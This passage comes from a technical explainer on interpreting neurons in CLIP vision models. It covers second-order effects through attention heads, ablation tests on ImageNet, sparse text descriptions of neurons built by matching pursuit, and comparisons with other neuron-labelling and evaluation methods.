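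Kamath and colleagues therefore split the attention scores as well. A score before the softmax is the dot product of a query and a key, so if the query and key are each a sum of parts, the score is a sum over pairs of parts. One important part of the key represented the name of an aunt or uncle. When they removed it from the keys of 3% to 10% of the heads, and changed nothing else directly, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names for aunts.

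The same split could show how much a CLIP neuron adds to a patch's attention score, but it would not fully explain the attention weight, which also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. Gandelsman and colleagues left the effects on queries and keys for future work.

### Longer routes to the embedding

A neuron's output on a patch also feeds into later MLP layers at that patch, where it can activate other neurons. Suppose an early neuron detects a curved edge, and a later neuron detects a wheel only when the early one has fired. If attention heads copy the wheel neuron's output but not the edge neuron's, the formula attributes the whole effect to the wheel neuron. The edge neuron's second-order effect is zero, even though CLIP needs that neuron to recognise the wheel. A small second-order effect is therefore weak evidence that an early-layer neuron is unimportant.

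A neuron's output can also reach the class token through an attention head and then change the MLP neurons that act there. This route probably matters less for classification because it ends in the direct effects of MLP layers, and variation in those effects has little influence on ImageNet accuracy.

Information can pass through several attention layers as well. One head may copy a neuron's output from one patch to another, and a later head may copy it from there to the class token. Elhage and colleagues call such a chain a virtual attention head, because two heads in a row act like one head with its own attention weights and matrix. The formula counts only chains of length one. In ViT-B/32, the number of longer chains grows quickly with the number of layers after the neuron:

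| Later layers | Single heads | Chains of two or more heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0 |
| 2 | 24 | 144 |
| 3 | 36 | 2,160 |
| 6 | 72 | about 4.8 million |

These counts don't show how much information the chains carry. Elhage and colleagues measured this in a language model with two attention layers and no MLPs by running it repeatedly with its attention weights fixed and limiting how many heads the information could pass through. Chains of two heads had only a small effect on the model's predictions, but they expected that these chains might matter much more in larger models.

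Some evidence from vision transformers supports that expectation. Jiang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on single tokens from DINOv2, which was trained on images without captions. The classifier labelled 84.5% of ImageNet pictures correctly from one of the unusually long patch tokens, 73.3% from a patch token in the centre of the picture, and 85.6% from the class token. A patch in a plain area could not give such high accuracy unless attention had copied information into its token from elsewhere in the picture. If the same happens in CLIP and a head then copies that token to the class token, the formula leaves out the contribution of neurons at the original patches.

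### Interactions between neurons

The formula measures each neuron's effect with all other neurons as they were in the original run, so it cannot predict what will happen when several concepts appear together in a new image. Gandelsman and colleagues give the example of a neuron that pushes the embedding towards "dog" but might not fire if another neuron is pushing it towards "frog".

Later neurons can also cancel what earlier ones write. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in language models, where some neurons seem to read information from the residual stream and write its negative, perhaps to free up space. Suppose one neuron adds a vector to a patch and a neuron in the next layer subtracts the same vector. If the only heads that attend to that patch are in layers after both neurons, nothing from either neuron reaches the embedding. The formula gives the neurons large second-order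 effects with opposite signs, which correctly add up to zero, but someone who examined only the first neuron would conclude that it strongly affects the embedding.

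## How large, how rare and how consistent the second-order effects are

Gandelsman and colleagues calculated the second-order effects of neurons in OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and measured how much ImageNet classification depends on them. For each validation image, they replaced the effects of all the neurons in one layer on the image embedding with something simpler, such as each neuron's average effect over the 5,000 training images, and classified the image again. The unchanged model classifies about 63% of the validation images correctly, according to Radford and colleagues.

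### The layers that matter most

Replacing each neuron's second-order effect with its average reduced accuracy most in layers 8, 9 and 10. The attention heads with the largest direct effects are in layers 9 to 11, so these neurons write to the patch tokens just before those heads copy from them. Earlier layers may still matter despite their small effects, because the formula counts their influence on later neurons as part of the later neurons' effects.

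*Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) supports the focus on attention heads with tests on four OpenCLIP models. Replacing everything the attention steps add to the embedding with averages cut accuracy to between 0.03% and 0.18%, about the level of random guessing among 1,000 classes. Doing the same for the MLP steps lowered accuracy by only about 1 point. A neuron in these models therefore has little influence on the label unless an attention head passes on its effect. The study did not calculate second-order effects, so it supports the reason for measuring them but does not confirm the results.

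### Most of a neuron's effect falls on a few images

Gandelsman and colleagues concluded that each neuron has a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images. For each neuron, they ranked the images by the length of its second-order effect. Accuracy barely changed when they kept the longest effects and replaced all the others with the neuron's average, but it fell substantially when they replaced only the effects on the 100 images where they were longest.

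The second test removes each neuron's contribution from a different set of 100 images. If each set is drawn from the same 5,000 images, the average image loses the contributions of about 61 of the layer's 3,072 neurons. Those few neurons evidently supply much of what the layer adds to that image's classification.

Ranking by length guarantees some contrast between the two tests, even for neurons that affect every image, but not a contrast this strong. If a neuron's effects followed a bell curve, the 2% of images farthest from the average would account for only about 14% of the variance. Replacing the effects on the other 98% would remove most of the neuron's variation, and accuracy should fall.

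The 2% figure seems to come from the researchers' choice of cutoff, since 100 images are 2% of 5,000. It also depends on which images are used. ImageNet's validation set has 1,000 classes of equal size, so 2% of the images corresponds to 20 classes, but about 120 of the classes are dog breeds. A neuron with a large effect on every dog image would therefore affect about 12% of the images, six times the limit. Such neurons may be uncommon, or their effect on most dog images may not matter much for accuracy, because the model has to tell the breeds apart. In a collection of pet photographs, the same neuron could be important for most of the images.

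### One direction per neuron

A neuron's second-order effect can point in a different direction for each image, because it is a sum over heads. Gandelsman and colleagues tested whether a single direction would do:

$$\phi_n^l(I) \approx x_n^l(I)\, r_n^l + b_n^l$$

The neuron's effects vary most along the direction $r_n^l$, their first principal component. The researchers calculated it from the images on which the neuron had its largest effects. The bias $b_n^l$ is the neuron's average effect. Only the coefficient $x_n^l(I)$ depends on the image, so one number per image replaces a 512-dimensional vector.

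The researchers made this replacement for every neuron in a layer, and accuracy hardly fell in any layer. This is weak evidence for the early layers, because replacing the effects with constants also does little harm there. In layer 9, however, constants reduce accuracy by about 34 points, to 29.6%. Allowing each neuron one number per image recovers nearly all of that loss, which is strong evidence that the single directions carry the information needed for classification.

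In layer 9, the first principal component explains only 48.2% of the variance in the neurons' effects, but approximating the effects with that component alone barely changes the classifier's performance.

One likely reason is that the missing parts cancel out when many neurons are added together. Suppose 60 neurons each add a vector of length 1 towards "dog" and another of length 1 in a random direction. The "dog" vectors add up to a length of 60, while the random vectors typically add up to a length of about √60, or 7.7. In a space with 512 dimensions, only about 0.3 of that 7.7 would typically lie along the direction of any particular text, so leaving out the random vectors would barely change the scores.

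Variance weights every direction in the joint space equally, but classification depends only on the directions that separate the 1,000 class names. A neuron's effect could vary a great deal between indoor and outdoor light without changing the predicted class.

Neither explanation was guaranteed to hold. If many neurons had the same leftover direction, the missing parts would add up instead of cancelling, and in CLIP's ResNets, using one direction per neuron does lose almost 4 points. The results for ViT-B/32 justify using one direction per neuron to reconstruct a whole layer. They are weaker support for describing an individual neuron by its direction, because there are no other neurons to cancel out what the direction misses, so even a perfect description of $r_n^l$ could leave out half of what the neuron does.

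### Why replacing one path costs more than removing the neurons

Gandelsman and colleagues compared the second-order effects in layer 9 with the indirect effects, which they measured by replacing the neurons' activations and recomputing the later layers:

| Effects replaced with averages in layer 9 | Accuracy | Variance explained by the first principal component |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 52.3% | 11.0% |
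| Second-order | 29.6% | 48.2% |

Replacing the neurons' activations causes a drop of about 11 points, while replacing only what travels along the paths through later heads causes a drop of about 34. This is surprising because replacing the activations interferes with every route to the embedding, including those paths.

Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the gap to self-repair, which can happen only if the later layers run again. When they replace the second-order effects, they edit the finished embedding and leave the rest of it unchanged from the original run.

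The counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues found in language models would produce the same gap without any backup switching on. In the earlier example, a neuron adds 4 to a score and a counterweight subtracts 2, leaving 2. Removing the neuron also removes the counterweight's effect, so the score falls to 0. Subtracting only the neuron's contribution from the finished score lowers it to −2, which is twice as large a drop.

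Part of the gap could also come from a difference in what the two replacements remove. A neuron's second-order effect depends on both its activations and the attention weights, so replacing the effect with its average removes variation from both, while replacing only the activations leaves the variation in the attention weights. Suppose a neuron always has an activation of 4 on the class token and 0 on every patch. A later head gives the class token a weight of 0.2 in one image and 0.6 in another, so the neuron's weighted average is 0.8 in the first and 2.4 in the second. Replacing the activations with their averages changes nothing, because they are the same in every image, but replacing the second-order effect with its average removes the difference between 0.8 and 2.4. The published comparison doesn't separate this cause from self-repair.

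Layer normalisation is a weaker explanation for the compensation. When part of a token disappears, normalisation can partly make up for the loss by enlarging the rest. Ahmad and colleagues found that this accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked in language models. In CLIP, the final rescaling also has almost no effect on the label, because cosine similarity ignores the length of the embedding.

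In CLIP's ResNets, the neurons that Bu and Gandelsman studied have only one attention layer after them, so no later layers can compensate. Replacing those neurons' activations did more damage than replacing their contributions, the reverse of the result for layer 9 of the vision transformer. This fits the idea that the transformer's later layers reduce the damage, though the two architectures differ in many other ways.

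### What the comparison shows about cause

CLIP's image classification accuracy is 52.3% when the layer's neurons are held at their averages. The 29.6% accuracy comes from an embedding that CLIP would not ordinarily produce, because later components first respond to the neurons and the neurons' contributions are then removed. It shows how much CLIP's class scores, in an ordinary run, rely on what these neurons contribute through later heads.

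This causal claim is limited to what would happen if the change reached the embedding only by those paths. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) introduce *MICLIP*, a method for labelling the internal units of vision models, and describe second-order effects as revealing each neuron's "causal semantic influence". That description is too strong if it means that removing a neuron would change the embedding by its second-order effect. The layer 9 results show that such predictions can be badly wrong, at least for a whole layer.

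Small differences in procedure can greatly change the results of this kind of experiment. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared two ways of removing each of the 144 attention heads in the language model GPT-2. The correct method removes a head before the projection that mixes the heads' outputs, and the naive method removes it after. The heads' effects under the two methods had a correlation of only 0.057.

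The first principal component explains more of the variance in second-order effects (48.2%) than in indirect effects (11.0%), partly because of how the two are defined. No more than 36 heads follow layer 9, so, apart from layer normalisation, each neuron's second-order effects lie within a space of at most 36 dimensions, whereas indirect effects can spread over all 512. If the second-order effects were spread evenly over 36 dimensions, the first component would explain about 3% of their variance. The actual figure is far higher, so the neurons do have preferred directions.

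The 34-point drop would be easier to interpret with a control for the size of the change to the embedding. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* compares each real ablation with a scrambled one, which adds a vector of the same length with its entries shuffled. In MambaVision, the scrambled vectors did almost exactly as much damage as the real ones. In DeiT-Small, an ordinary vision transformer, the real ablations did up to 4.2 points more damage. Gandelsman and colleagues' single-direction test is a partial substitute for this control, since it removes about half of each neuron's variation with almost no loss of accuracy. But the removed parts may largely cancel when summed, which would make the total change to the embedding much smaller than in the full ablation. Replacing the second-order effects with shuffled vectors whose total has the same length would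 show whether the drop depends on the direction of the change or only on its size.

### From a whole layer to a single neuron

All the accuracy figures come from changing 3,072 neurons at once, but the conclusions are about each neuron. If the 34 points were divided equally, each neuron would account for about 0.01 points, or five or six of the 50,000 validation images, so one unusual neuron would not be noticeable in a result for the whole layer.

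Dividing the accuracy loss equally among the neurons isn't realistic either. Their second-order effects add up exactly in the embedding, but accuracy changes only when one class overtakes another, as in the earlier example of ten redundant neurons. Removing whole components and rerunning the network can also add interactions between them. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* reports that removing all the blocks of one type did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as removing each block alone did in total. A large drop in accuracy for a layer therefore doesn't imply that its typical neuron matters on its own.

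The reverse inference, from all neurons to one, is somewhat safer. If replacing the small effects of all 3,072 neurons together hardly changes accuracy, replacing those of one neuron will usually change it even less. But the errors from different neurons can cancel out in the joint test, and the test could miss a few neurons that don't fit the pattern. For example, thirty neurons that affected every image in several directions would make up only about 1% of the layer.

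There is some reason to expect such differences between neurons. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for neurons in OpenCLIP models whose activations match those of a neuron in a separately trained image generator. They showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that activated each neuron most and asked whether the images shared a single visual feature. As the models grew, the share of neurons whose images shared a feature rose among the matched neurons and fell among the rest. The matched neurons also became a smaller fraction of the total. The test measures what activates a neuron, and a neuron can be selective in its activations without having a consistent second-order effect. Still, the results suggest that an average over a layer may combine two quite different populations.

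To support the claims about individual neurons, researchers could report the explained variance for each neuron instead of one figure for the layer. They could also replace one neuron's effect on its top images and measure the change in the class scores, which would change well before the label did.

### Other images and models

Gandelsman and colleagues repeated the tests for layers 8 to 10 on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. The results followed the same pattern as on photographs. The rarity of the effects and their single directions are therefore less likely to be peculiar to photographs, although the images still show only ImageNet classes.

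They also tested the larger model ViT-L-14 on 10% of the ImageNet validation set. The largest drop in accuracy from ablating a layer was smaller than in ViT-B/32, and the effects were spread over more layers. The neurons' effects were again rare, and one direction per neuron was again enough to preserve accuracy. Each layer may matter less because the larger model has twice as many layers doing the same work. But it was also trained on a different dataset, the public LAION collection, while OpenAI trained ViT-B/32 on its own data, so we can't tell from this comparison whether size or training data made the difference.

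As of late 2026, no independent group appears to have repeated the layer, rarity or single-direction tests on a CLIP vision transformer, and no one appears to have published such tests on SigLIP 2. The closest follow-up is the ResNet study, which shares an author with the original and did not find the single-direction result for whole neurons. The findings are well supported for ViT-B/32 on ImageNet classes, but the evidence for other CLIP transformers comes mainly from one larger model tested by the same researchers.

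## Describing a neuron with a short weighted list of texts

If one direction in the joint space can stand for a neuron's second-order effect, the next step is to put that direction into words. Gandelsman and colleagues write it as a weighted sum of text embeddings:

$$r_n^l \approx \sum_{j} \gamma_j\, M_{\text{text}}(t_j)$$

Here $t_j$ is a text from a large pool, $M_{\text{text}}(t_j)$ is its embedding and $\gamma_j$ is its weight. Only a few of the weights are nonzero, and their texts form the neuron's sparse text description. Listing the ten closest texts instead might give ten phrases that all mean "snow".

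### Matching pursuit

There are more than 10¹⁶ ways to choose four texts from 30,000, so nobody can try them all. Gandelsman and colleagues use orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard algorithm that adds one text at a time:

1. Take the dot product of every text in the pool with the target direction, and pick the text with the largest value, ignoring the sign.
2. Refit the weights of all the texts picked so far, so that their sum comes as close as possible to the target.
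3. Subtract that sum from the target, and repeat with what remains until the list is long enough.

Suppose a neuron's direction is (2, 1) and the pool has three texts, a = "boat" at (1, 0), b = "yacht" at (0.8, 0.6) and c = "luxury" at (0, 1).

| Round | What remains | Dot product with a | With b | With c | Text picked | List after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2 | 2.2 | 1 | b | 2.2b |
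| 2 | (0.24, −0.32) | 0.24 | 0 | −0.32 | c | 2.5b − 0.5c |

The list now reproduces the target exactly. Refitting raised the weight of b from 2.2 to 2.5, because c can now cancel the excess that b adds.

### What a negative weight means

A text's weight depends on the other texts in the list, so a negative weight does not mean that the neuron opposes the text. For example, the direction of the neuron described by 2.5 "yacht" − 0.5 "luxury" has a dot product of 1 with "luxury", so the neuron raises the score for that word. The weight is negative because 2.5 "yacht" on its own has a larger dot product with "luxury" than the neuron's direction does. The same direction is also exactly 2 "boat" + 1 "luxury", and its dot product with "luxury" is the same whichever list is used.

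A text can also get a negative weight when it is unrelated to the neuron. CLIP's text embeddings all point partly in the same direction, whatever the texts mean. Suppose embeddings have three entries, the first of which is this shared part, with "snow" at (0.8, 0.6, 0) and "bucket" at (0.8, 0, 0.6). If the neuron's direction is (0, 1, 0), its dot product with "bucket" is zero, but the best fit with both texts is 1.02 "snow" − 0.65 "bucket", because subtracting "bucket" cancels some of the shared part that "snow" adds. The published formula uses text embeddings without subtracting their average, so this could explain some of the puzzling negative texts in the neuron lists.

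The sign of a whole list is uncertain too. A principal component fixes a line through the data, and either end can count as positive. One list for neuron #974 has negative weights for "Photograph taken during a race" and "Silhouette of a running dog", and a positive weight for a hammerhead shark among other sea creatures. Another list for the same neuron, from a different pool, has positive weights for "runners" and "races" and a negative weight for "dolphin". The two lists largely agree if we reverse every sign in one.

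Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, avoid these difficulties by forbidding negative weights. Their method describes the whole embedding of an image, not a neuron, typically with 5 to 20 terms. It chooses these from 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word phrases common in LAION dataset captions. They argue that most concepts, such as "tiger", have no opposite, and they found that even antonyms do not point in opposite directions in CLIP. Allowing negative weights improved the fit slightly, but the lists matched human captions less well. They also subtract the average image embedding from the images and the average text embedding from the texts, which removes the shared part.

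In the yacht example, forbidding negative weights would give 0.67 "boat" + 1.67 "yacht", which is also exact and easier to read. This rule suits images, which either contain a thing or don't, but it suits neurons less well because a neuron can lower the score for a text.

### Text pools and list sizes

Gandelsman and colleagues tried three pools of texts. One contained the 10,000 most common English words, and another contained the 30,000 most common. For the third, they asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) for 40 characteristics shared by almost all images of each ImageNet class, which gave about 28,000 different image descriptions. They told the model not to name the class, but some texts in the pool do name an ImageNet dog breed.

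Lists of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 texts were tested for every neuron in layer 9 of ViT-B/32. In each test, every neuron's direction was replaced by the weighted sum of its texts, all the neurons' second-order effects were rebuilt at once, and accuracy was measured on 10% of the ImageNet validation images. With 128 texts per neuron, accuracy came close to that of the original model. Image descriptions did better than single words in short lists, but the gap disappeared in longer ones.

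The descriptions had an advantage because ChatGPT wrote them about the same 1,000 classes that the test uses. The better results for short lists may therefore come partly from this shared subject matter rather than from full phrases. Using a pool of descriptions of unrelated images would separate these two effects.

The test is also less demanding than it may seem, because the texts supply only the direction. The coefficient for each image still comes from the neuron's real effect, so the test doesn't measure how well the texts can be used to predict which images the neuron affects.

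### Would random directions do as well?

The joint space of ViT-B/32 has 512 dimensions, so 128 random vectors, picked without looking at the target, would capture a quarter of the target's squared length on average. By a rough estimate, the 128 best matches from a pool of 30,000 random vectors would capture about three-quarters once their weights were fitted. Matching pursuit should do better still, since it chooses each new vector to fit the part of the target not yet captured.

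A long list of meaningless vectors might therefore also restore much of the accuracy, especially since errors in different neurons can cancel. Gandelsman and colleagues did not report this control for neurons. The result for 128 texts shows that text embeddings can reproduce the neurons' directions, but it is weak evidence that the texts describe what the neurons do.

Two related experiments suggest that the meaning of the texts does matter in shorter lists. In the TextSpan test on attention heads, Gandelsman and colleagues found that random vectors did worse than generated descriptions at every size from 10 to 60 texts per head. Bhalla and colleagues compared their vocabulary with 15,000 random vectors and found that the two often came equally close to the original image embedding in cosine similarity, but the words gave much better zero-shot accuracy. The researchers suggest that the embedding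 also contains variation with no clear meaning, such as lighting, which words do not capture and classification does not need.

This second result shows that a random list can match a direction as closely as a list of words does, so closeness alone is a poor way to judge a list. Repeating the neuron test with random pools at every list size would show how much of the accuracy depends on the words' meaning, and the shorter lists would be the most informative.

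### Three neurons from layer 9

Readers of the study see only four texts per neuron from each pool, taken from lists of 128. The signs are those of the weights:

| Neuron | Image descriptions | Common words |
|---|---|---|
| #4 | + falling snowflakes; + a person in extreme weather; − a bucket in a construction site; + a holiday service | + snowy; + frost; + closings; + advent |
| #2914 | + a stretch limousine; + a suit with pinstripes; + a caricature with a celebrity endorsing the brand; + a Bullmastiff's neck folds | + motorhome; + yacht; + cirrus; + cabriolet |
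| #2002 | + a sustainable living option; + a train yard; − snow-covered rooftops; + rescue equipment | − genres; + governance; + gravel; + conserve |

Neuron #4 is the easiest to interpret. Both lists are about snow and winter, and "closings" fits if it refers to schools closing in a snowstorm. The holiday service and "advent" suggest Christmas. Only the bucket doesn't fit, and for the reasons above, its negative weight doesn't necessarily mean that the neuron lowers the score for buckets.

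To check the lists, Gandelsman and colleagues looked at the images where each neuron's second-order effect had the largest norm, again from 10% of the validation set. For #2914 these show cars and boats, which fits "cabriolet" and "yacht", and they take this as evidence that the neuron is polysemantic. A looser concept such as expensive vehicles would cover the limousine, the yacht and perhaps the pinstriped suit, but not the dog's neck. "Cirrus" can mean a cloud, a make of light aircraft or an old Chrysler car, and we can't tell from the word alone which of these CLIP's embedding represents.

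None of the four descriptions of neuron #2914 mentions a boat, but one of the four words does. A reader who saw only the descriptions would not expect a yacht. The choice of the pool of texts can therefore determine which of a neuron's concepts a reader learns about.

Neuron #2002 is much harder. Gravel belongs in a train yard, and "conserve" goes with sustainable living, but a photograph can't show "governance" or "genres". Gandelsman and colleagues report that the texts match the top ten images for this neuron too. With eight texts on such varied subjects, though, a person could find a match in many sets of images. A fairer test would ask people to match several neurons' images to their lists without knowing the correct pairs.

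### What four texts leave out

Keeping the four texts with the largest weights from a list of 128 may not give the best list of four, because two nearly parallel texts can get large weights that mostly cancel. For example, the direction (1, 0.5) is 5 times the text (0.995, 0.1) minus about 4 times the text (1, 0). Those weights would rank at the top by size, but the texts are near-synonyms, and the neuron raises the score for both even though one has a negative weight.

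The reconstruction test achieved good accuracy with the full lists of texts, so it doesn't show that the four texts displayed for a neuron describe it well. When Gandelsman and colleagues extended the sets of top images from 10 to 50, concepts that the four texts don't cover began to appear. Their eight published examples, from a layer of 3,072 neurons, are too few to show how often a short list is readable.

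These lists are best treated as hypotheses about a neuron. Publishing each text's dot product with the neuron's direction, next to the text's weight, would at least make the signs clear. Reporting how well the four texts alone reproduce the direction would also help.

### Labelling a neuron by what activates it

Most automatic labelling methods describe the images that activate a neuron, not what the neuron adds to the output. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) uses CLIP to label neurons in other networks. CLIP scores each image in a set against each of 20,000 common English words. The method records a neuron's activations on the same images and chooses the word whose scores fit them best, giving the most weight to the images that activate the neuron strongly. It needs no labelled data and can label five layers of a ResNet-50 in four minutes. Oikarinen and Weng judged the labels a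 good match for 65.5% of 500 randomly chosen neurons.

MILAN, which *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced, writes a free-form caption for the image regions that activate a neuron most. Its captioning model learned from human descriptions of such regions. As *CoSy* (2024) explains, MILAN looks for a caption s with a high value of

$$\log p(s \mid \text{regions}) - \lambda \log p(s)$$

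The second term penalises captions that suit almost any neuron. Suppose λ is 1, and "animals" has a probability of 0.5 for these regions and 0.25 in general, while "Chihuahuas" has probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001. The scores are 0.7 and 4.6, so MILAN chooses the more specific caption. However, MILAN needs human captions, which limits it to images like those in its training set.

If a neuron fires on dollar signs and moves the embedding towards "piggy bank", its activation label would be "dollar signs" and its second-order description would be "piggy bank". In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) call these two kinds of explanation input-based and output-based, and they class the second-order method as output-based. They think an ideal account of a neuron would include both.

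Shi and colleagues try to combine the two with MICLIP. They train a linear map from a layer's activations into CLIP's joint space, so that the result lies close to the embeddings of both the input image and the label the network predicted. They then apply the map to one neuron's activation by itself and look for the nearest concepts. This also works for networks that, unlike CLIP, have no built-in path to a joint space. But the map is fitted to correlations, so a neuron that merely fires alongside the ones responsible for a prediction could get the same label as they do, whereas the second-order method uses the network's actual weights.

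### Tests of neuron descriptions

Comparing a description with a neuron's top images is a common check, but it can't detect a description that is too broad. In an example from Oikarinen and colleagues, a neuron fires for pictures of two dogs and a cat but not for pictures of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, so the right description is "pet".

| Description | Share of activating images that fit it | Share of fitting images that activate the neuron | Overlap |
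|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| "cat" | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| "pet" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "animal" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The overlap is the number of images that both fit the description and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either. Only this last measure singles out "pet". Looking at the top images gives only the first column, in which "animal" scores as high as "pet".

They turned this into two tests for 18 measures of description quality. One test removes a random half of a correct concept's labels, and the other adds as many wrong labels as there are right ones. A good measure should give a lower score in both cases. Only five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1-score, overlap and the area under the precision-recall curve. Most of the others failed because they handle rare concepts poorly. This matters particularly for CLIP's neurons, which have large effects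 on few images. The tests are for input-based explanations, so they don't directly assess the second-order lists, but comparing those lists with top images has the same weakness.

A large pool of texts brings a further risk, since with enough candidates some will fit by luck. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove limits on this error. For simple accuracy, with n images and |C| candidate concepts, the measured score of every candidate is within

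$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true score, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 30,000 candidates, 5,000 images and δ = 0.05, that is 3.7 percentage points. If the score uses only the images that activate the neuron, n is the number of those images. With 100 of them, the margin grows to 26 points. A label that seems to fit the top 100 images well may therefore owe much of its score to chance.

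Yan and colleagues also measure how stable a neuron's label is. They draw many random samples from the image set, relabel the neuron with each one, and report a set of candidate concepts that should contain the right one with a stated probability. The same procedure would suit the second-order lists, because a different sample of images could change a neuron's direction, its list and its top four texts.

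The strictest test of a description is how well it predicts the neuron's activation on new images. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) applied this test to several methods, using a SigLIP model to estimate how strongly each image shows the described concepts. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, predictions from CLIP-Dissect's labels had an average correlation of only 0.19 with the real activations, and those from MILAN's captions 0.09. The labels that had looked like a good match for most neurons therefore predicted their activations poorly.

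Oikarinen and Weng did better, with a correlation of 0.38, by describing each neuron as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts fitted to its whole range of activations. These sums resemble the second-order lists, except that their weights predict when the neuron fires. For one neuron, the sum begins with 2.78 "snowmobile", 2.60 "ski" and 1.97 "sled". The same neuron responds more weakly to dogs and similar animals, which methods based on top images miss.

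Even these descriptions are incomplete. When Oikarinen and Weng replaced a neuron's activations with the predicted ones, the average score was 0.07, on a scale where 0 is no better than using the neuron's average activation and 1 is perfect. The second-order reconstruction looks far more successful, but it takes the coefficient for each image from the real neuron.

The same study casts doubt on relying on the images that activate a neuron most. In the ResNet-50, the top 2% of images accounted for about 10% of a neuron's total impact on the network's accuracy and loss. This seems to conflict with the finding that CLIP's neurons matter on fewer than 2% of images. However, Oikarinen and Weng studied an ordinary classifier, ranked images by activation, and added up every small change, whether it helped or hurt. Gandelsman and colleagues ranked images by the length of the second-order effect and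 measured only accuracy. Applying both measures to one CLIP model would show whether the neurons' weaker effects add up to something the lists leave out.

Work on language models has found similar problems. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) looked for rules that describe the text on which a sparse autoencoder's neurons fire. It found a rule for 79% of random neurons, but only 26% passed a test on held-out data. The rule usually described only the core of what the neuron responds to. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) gives each feature several descriptions and a score for how varied they are. The second-order lists could benefit from something similar, because a flat list doesn't show whether "yacht" and "cabriolet" are two concepts or parts of one.

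### Finding the concepts in an image

Gandelsman and colleagues also used the lists in reverse, to describe an image by the neurons that are active on it. They count a neuron as active when its second-order effect is longer than on 98% of ImageNet images. Each word j then gets the score

$$w_j = \sum_{n\ \text{active}} \gamma_j^{n}\, \lVert \phi_n(I) \rVert$$

where $\gamma_j^n$ is the word's weight in neuron n's list and $\lVert \phi_n(I) \rVert$ is the length of the neuron's effect on the image. Suppose one active neuron has an effect of length 3 and weights of 0.5 for "snow" and 0.2 for "sled", and another has length 2 and weights of 0.1 for "snow" and 0.4 for "dog". "Snow" scores 1.7, "dog" 0.8 and "sled" 0.6.

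In the published examples, each image activated between 29 and 59 of the 3,072 neurons in layer 9. Gandelsman and colleagues report that the ten highest-scoring words related to the objects in the image and to where they were, but they give no accuracy figures. The formula also has a weakness, because it uses a length, which is never negative. A neuron that pushes the embedding opposite to the neuron's usual direction therefore still adds its words with their usual signs.

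The top word appeared in the lists of only one or two of the active neurons, so one bad list could change the result. Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge that SpLiCE can find an image's concepts more directly, by decomposing the image embedding. However, SpLiCE does not identify which neurons those concepts came from.

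## From neuron to embedding in CLIP's ResNet models

The multimodal neurons that Goh and colleagues found in CLIP's ResNets feed directly into the attention pooling layer, which outputs the image embedding. Each path from a neuron to the embedding therefore passes through exactly one attention head. Unlike the second-order effects in a vision transformer, the contributions of all these neurons add up to the whole embedding, apart from a constant.

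### The 2021 approximation

Goh and colleagues wanted to know which neurons raise an image's score for a given text. Attention pooling complicates this because its attention weights change from image to image. They therefore ignored where in the image a neuron fires and approximated the score as

$$\text{score} \approx x^{T} W t = \sum_n x_n\,(Wt)_n$$

Here x is the list of neuron activations, t is the text embedding and W is a fixed matrix. The formula omits the division by the vectors' lengths. It is bilinear, so it is a weighted sum of the neuron activations when the text is fixed, and a weighted sum of the text embedding's entries when the image is fixed.

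For a given text, Wt contains one weight per neuron. Suppose "I feel jealous" has a weight of 0.5 for a neuron that responds to success and 0.4 for one that responds to grumpy faces. If an image activates them at 2 and 3, these two neurons add 1.0 + 1.2 = 2.2 to the image's score for that text.

Goh and colleagues also used the formula to find the text that best matches a neuron. They used hill climbing, which makes small changes to a text and keeps those that raise the score. For a neuron that responds to shocked faces, the search found a text beginning with "omg!". For one that responds to jails, it found "mason correctional corrections". Much of the output is gibberish because the search optimises only the score, not grammar. The researchers also picked the published examples by hand from a set of 28, so these may be clearer than usual. In these cases, at least, the text that best matches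 a neuron's effect on the output agrees with the pictures that activate it.

### Emotions as combinations of neurons

English has many more words for emotions than CLIP has emotion neurons. To see how the model represents the rest, Goh and colleagues put each emotion word into three sentences, such as "i am feeling {emotion}", and calculated Wt for each. They trained a sparse classifier to tell the emotions apart from these lists of neuron weights, using as few neurons as possible. Finally, they removed by hand some neurons that respond to pairs of letters or words.

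| Emotion | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Jealous | success + grumpy |
| Bored | relaxed + grumpy |
| Intimate | soft smile + heart − sick |
| Interested | question mark + heart |
| Inquisitive | question mark + shocked |
| Surprised | celebration + shock |

Some of the combinations include objects or events. A lightning neuron contributes to "powerful", and a neuron for the years 2000 to 2012 contributes to "embarrassed". Others contain stereotypes, such as a neuron for Asian culture in "pressured" and one for overweight people in "confident".

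Because the classifier distinguishes between emotions, each combination shows what sets one emotion apart from the others. The combination for "jealous", for example, may leave out neurons that raise the scores for both "jealous" and most other emotions. Goh and colleagues checked the combinations by running the model on a blank image and artificially raising the activation of the top neuron in each one. The score for the matching emotion word rose every time. This is good evidence that the top neuron has the predicted effect, but it doesn't test the other neurons or the combination as a whole.

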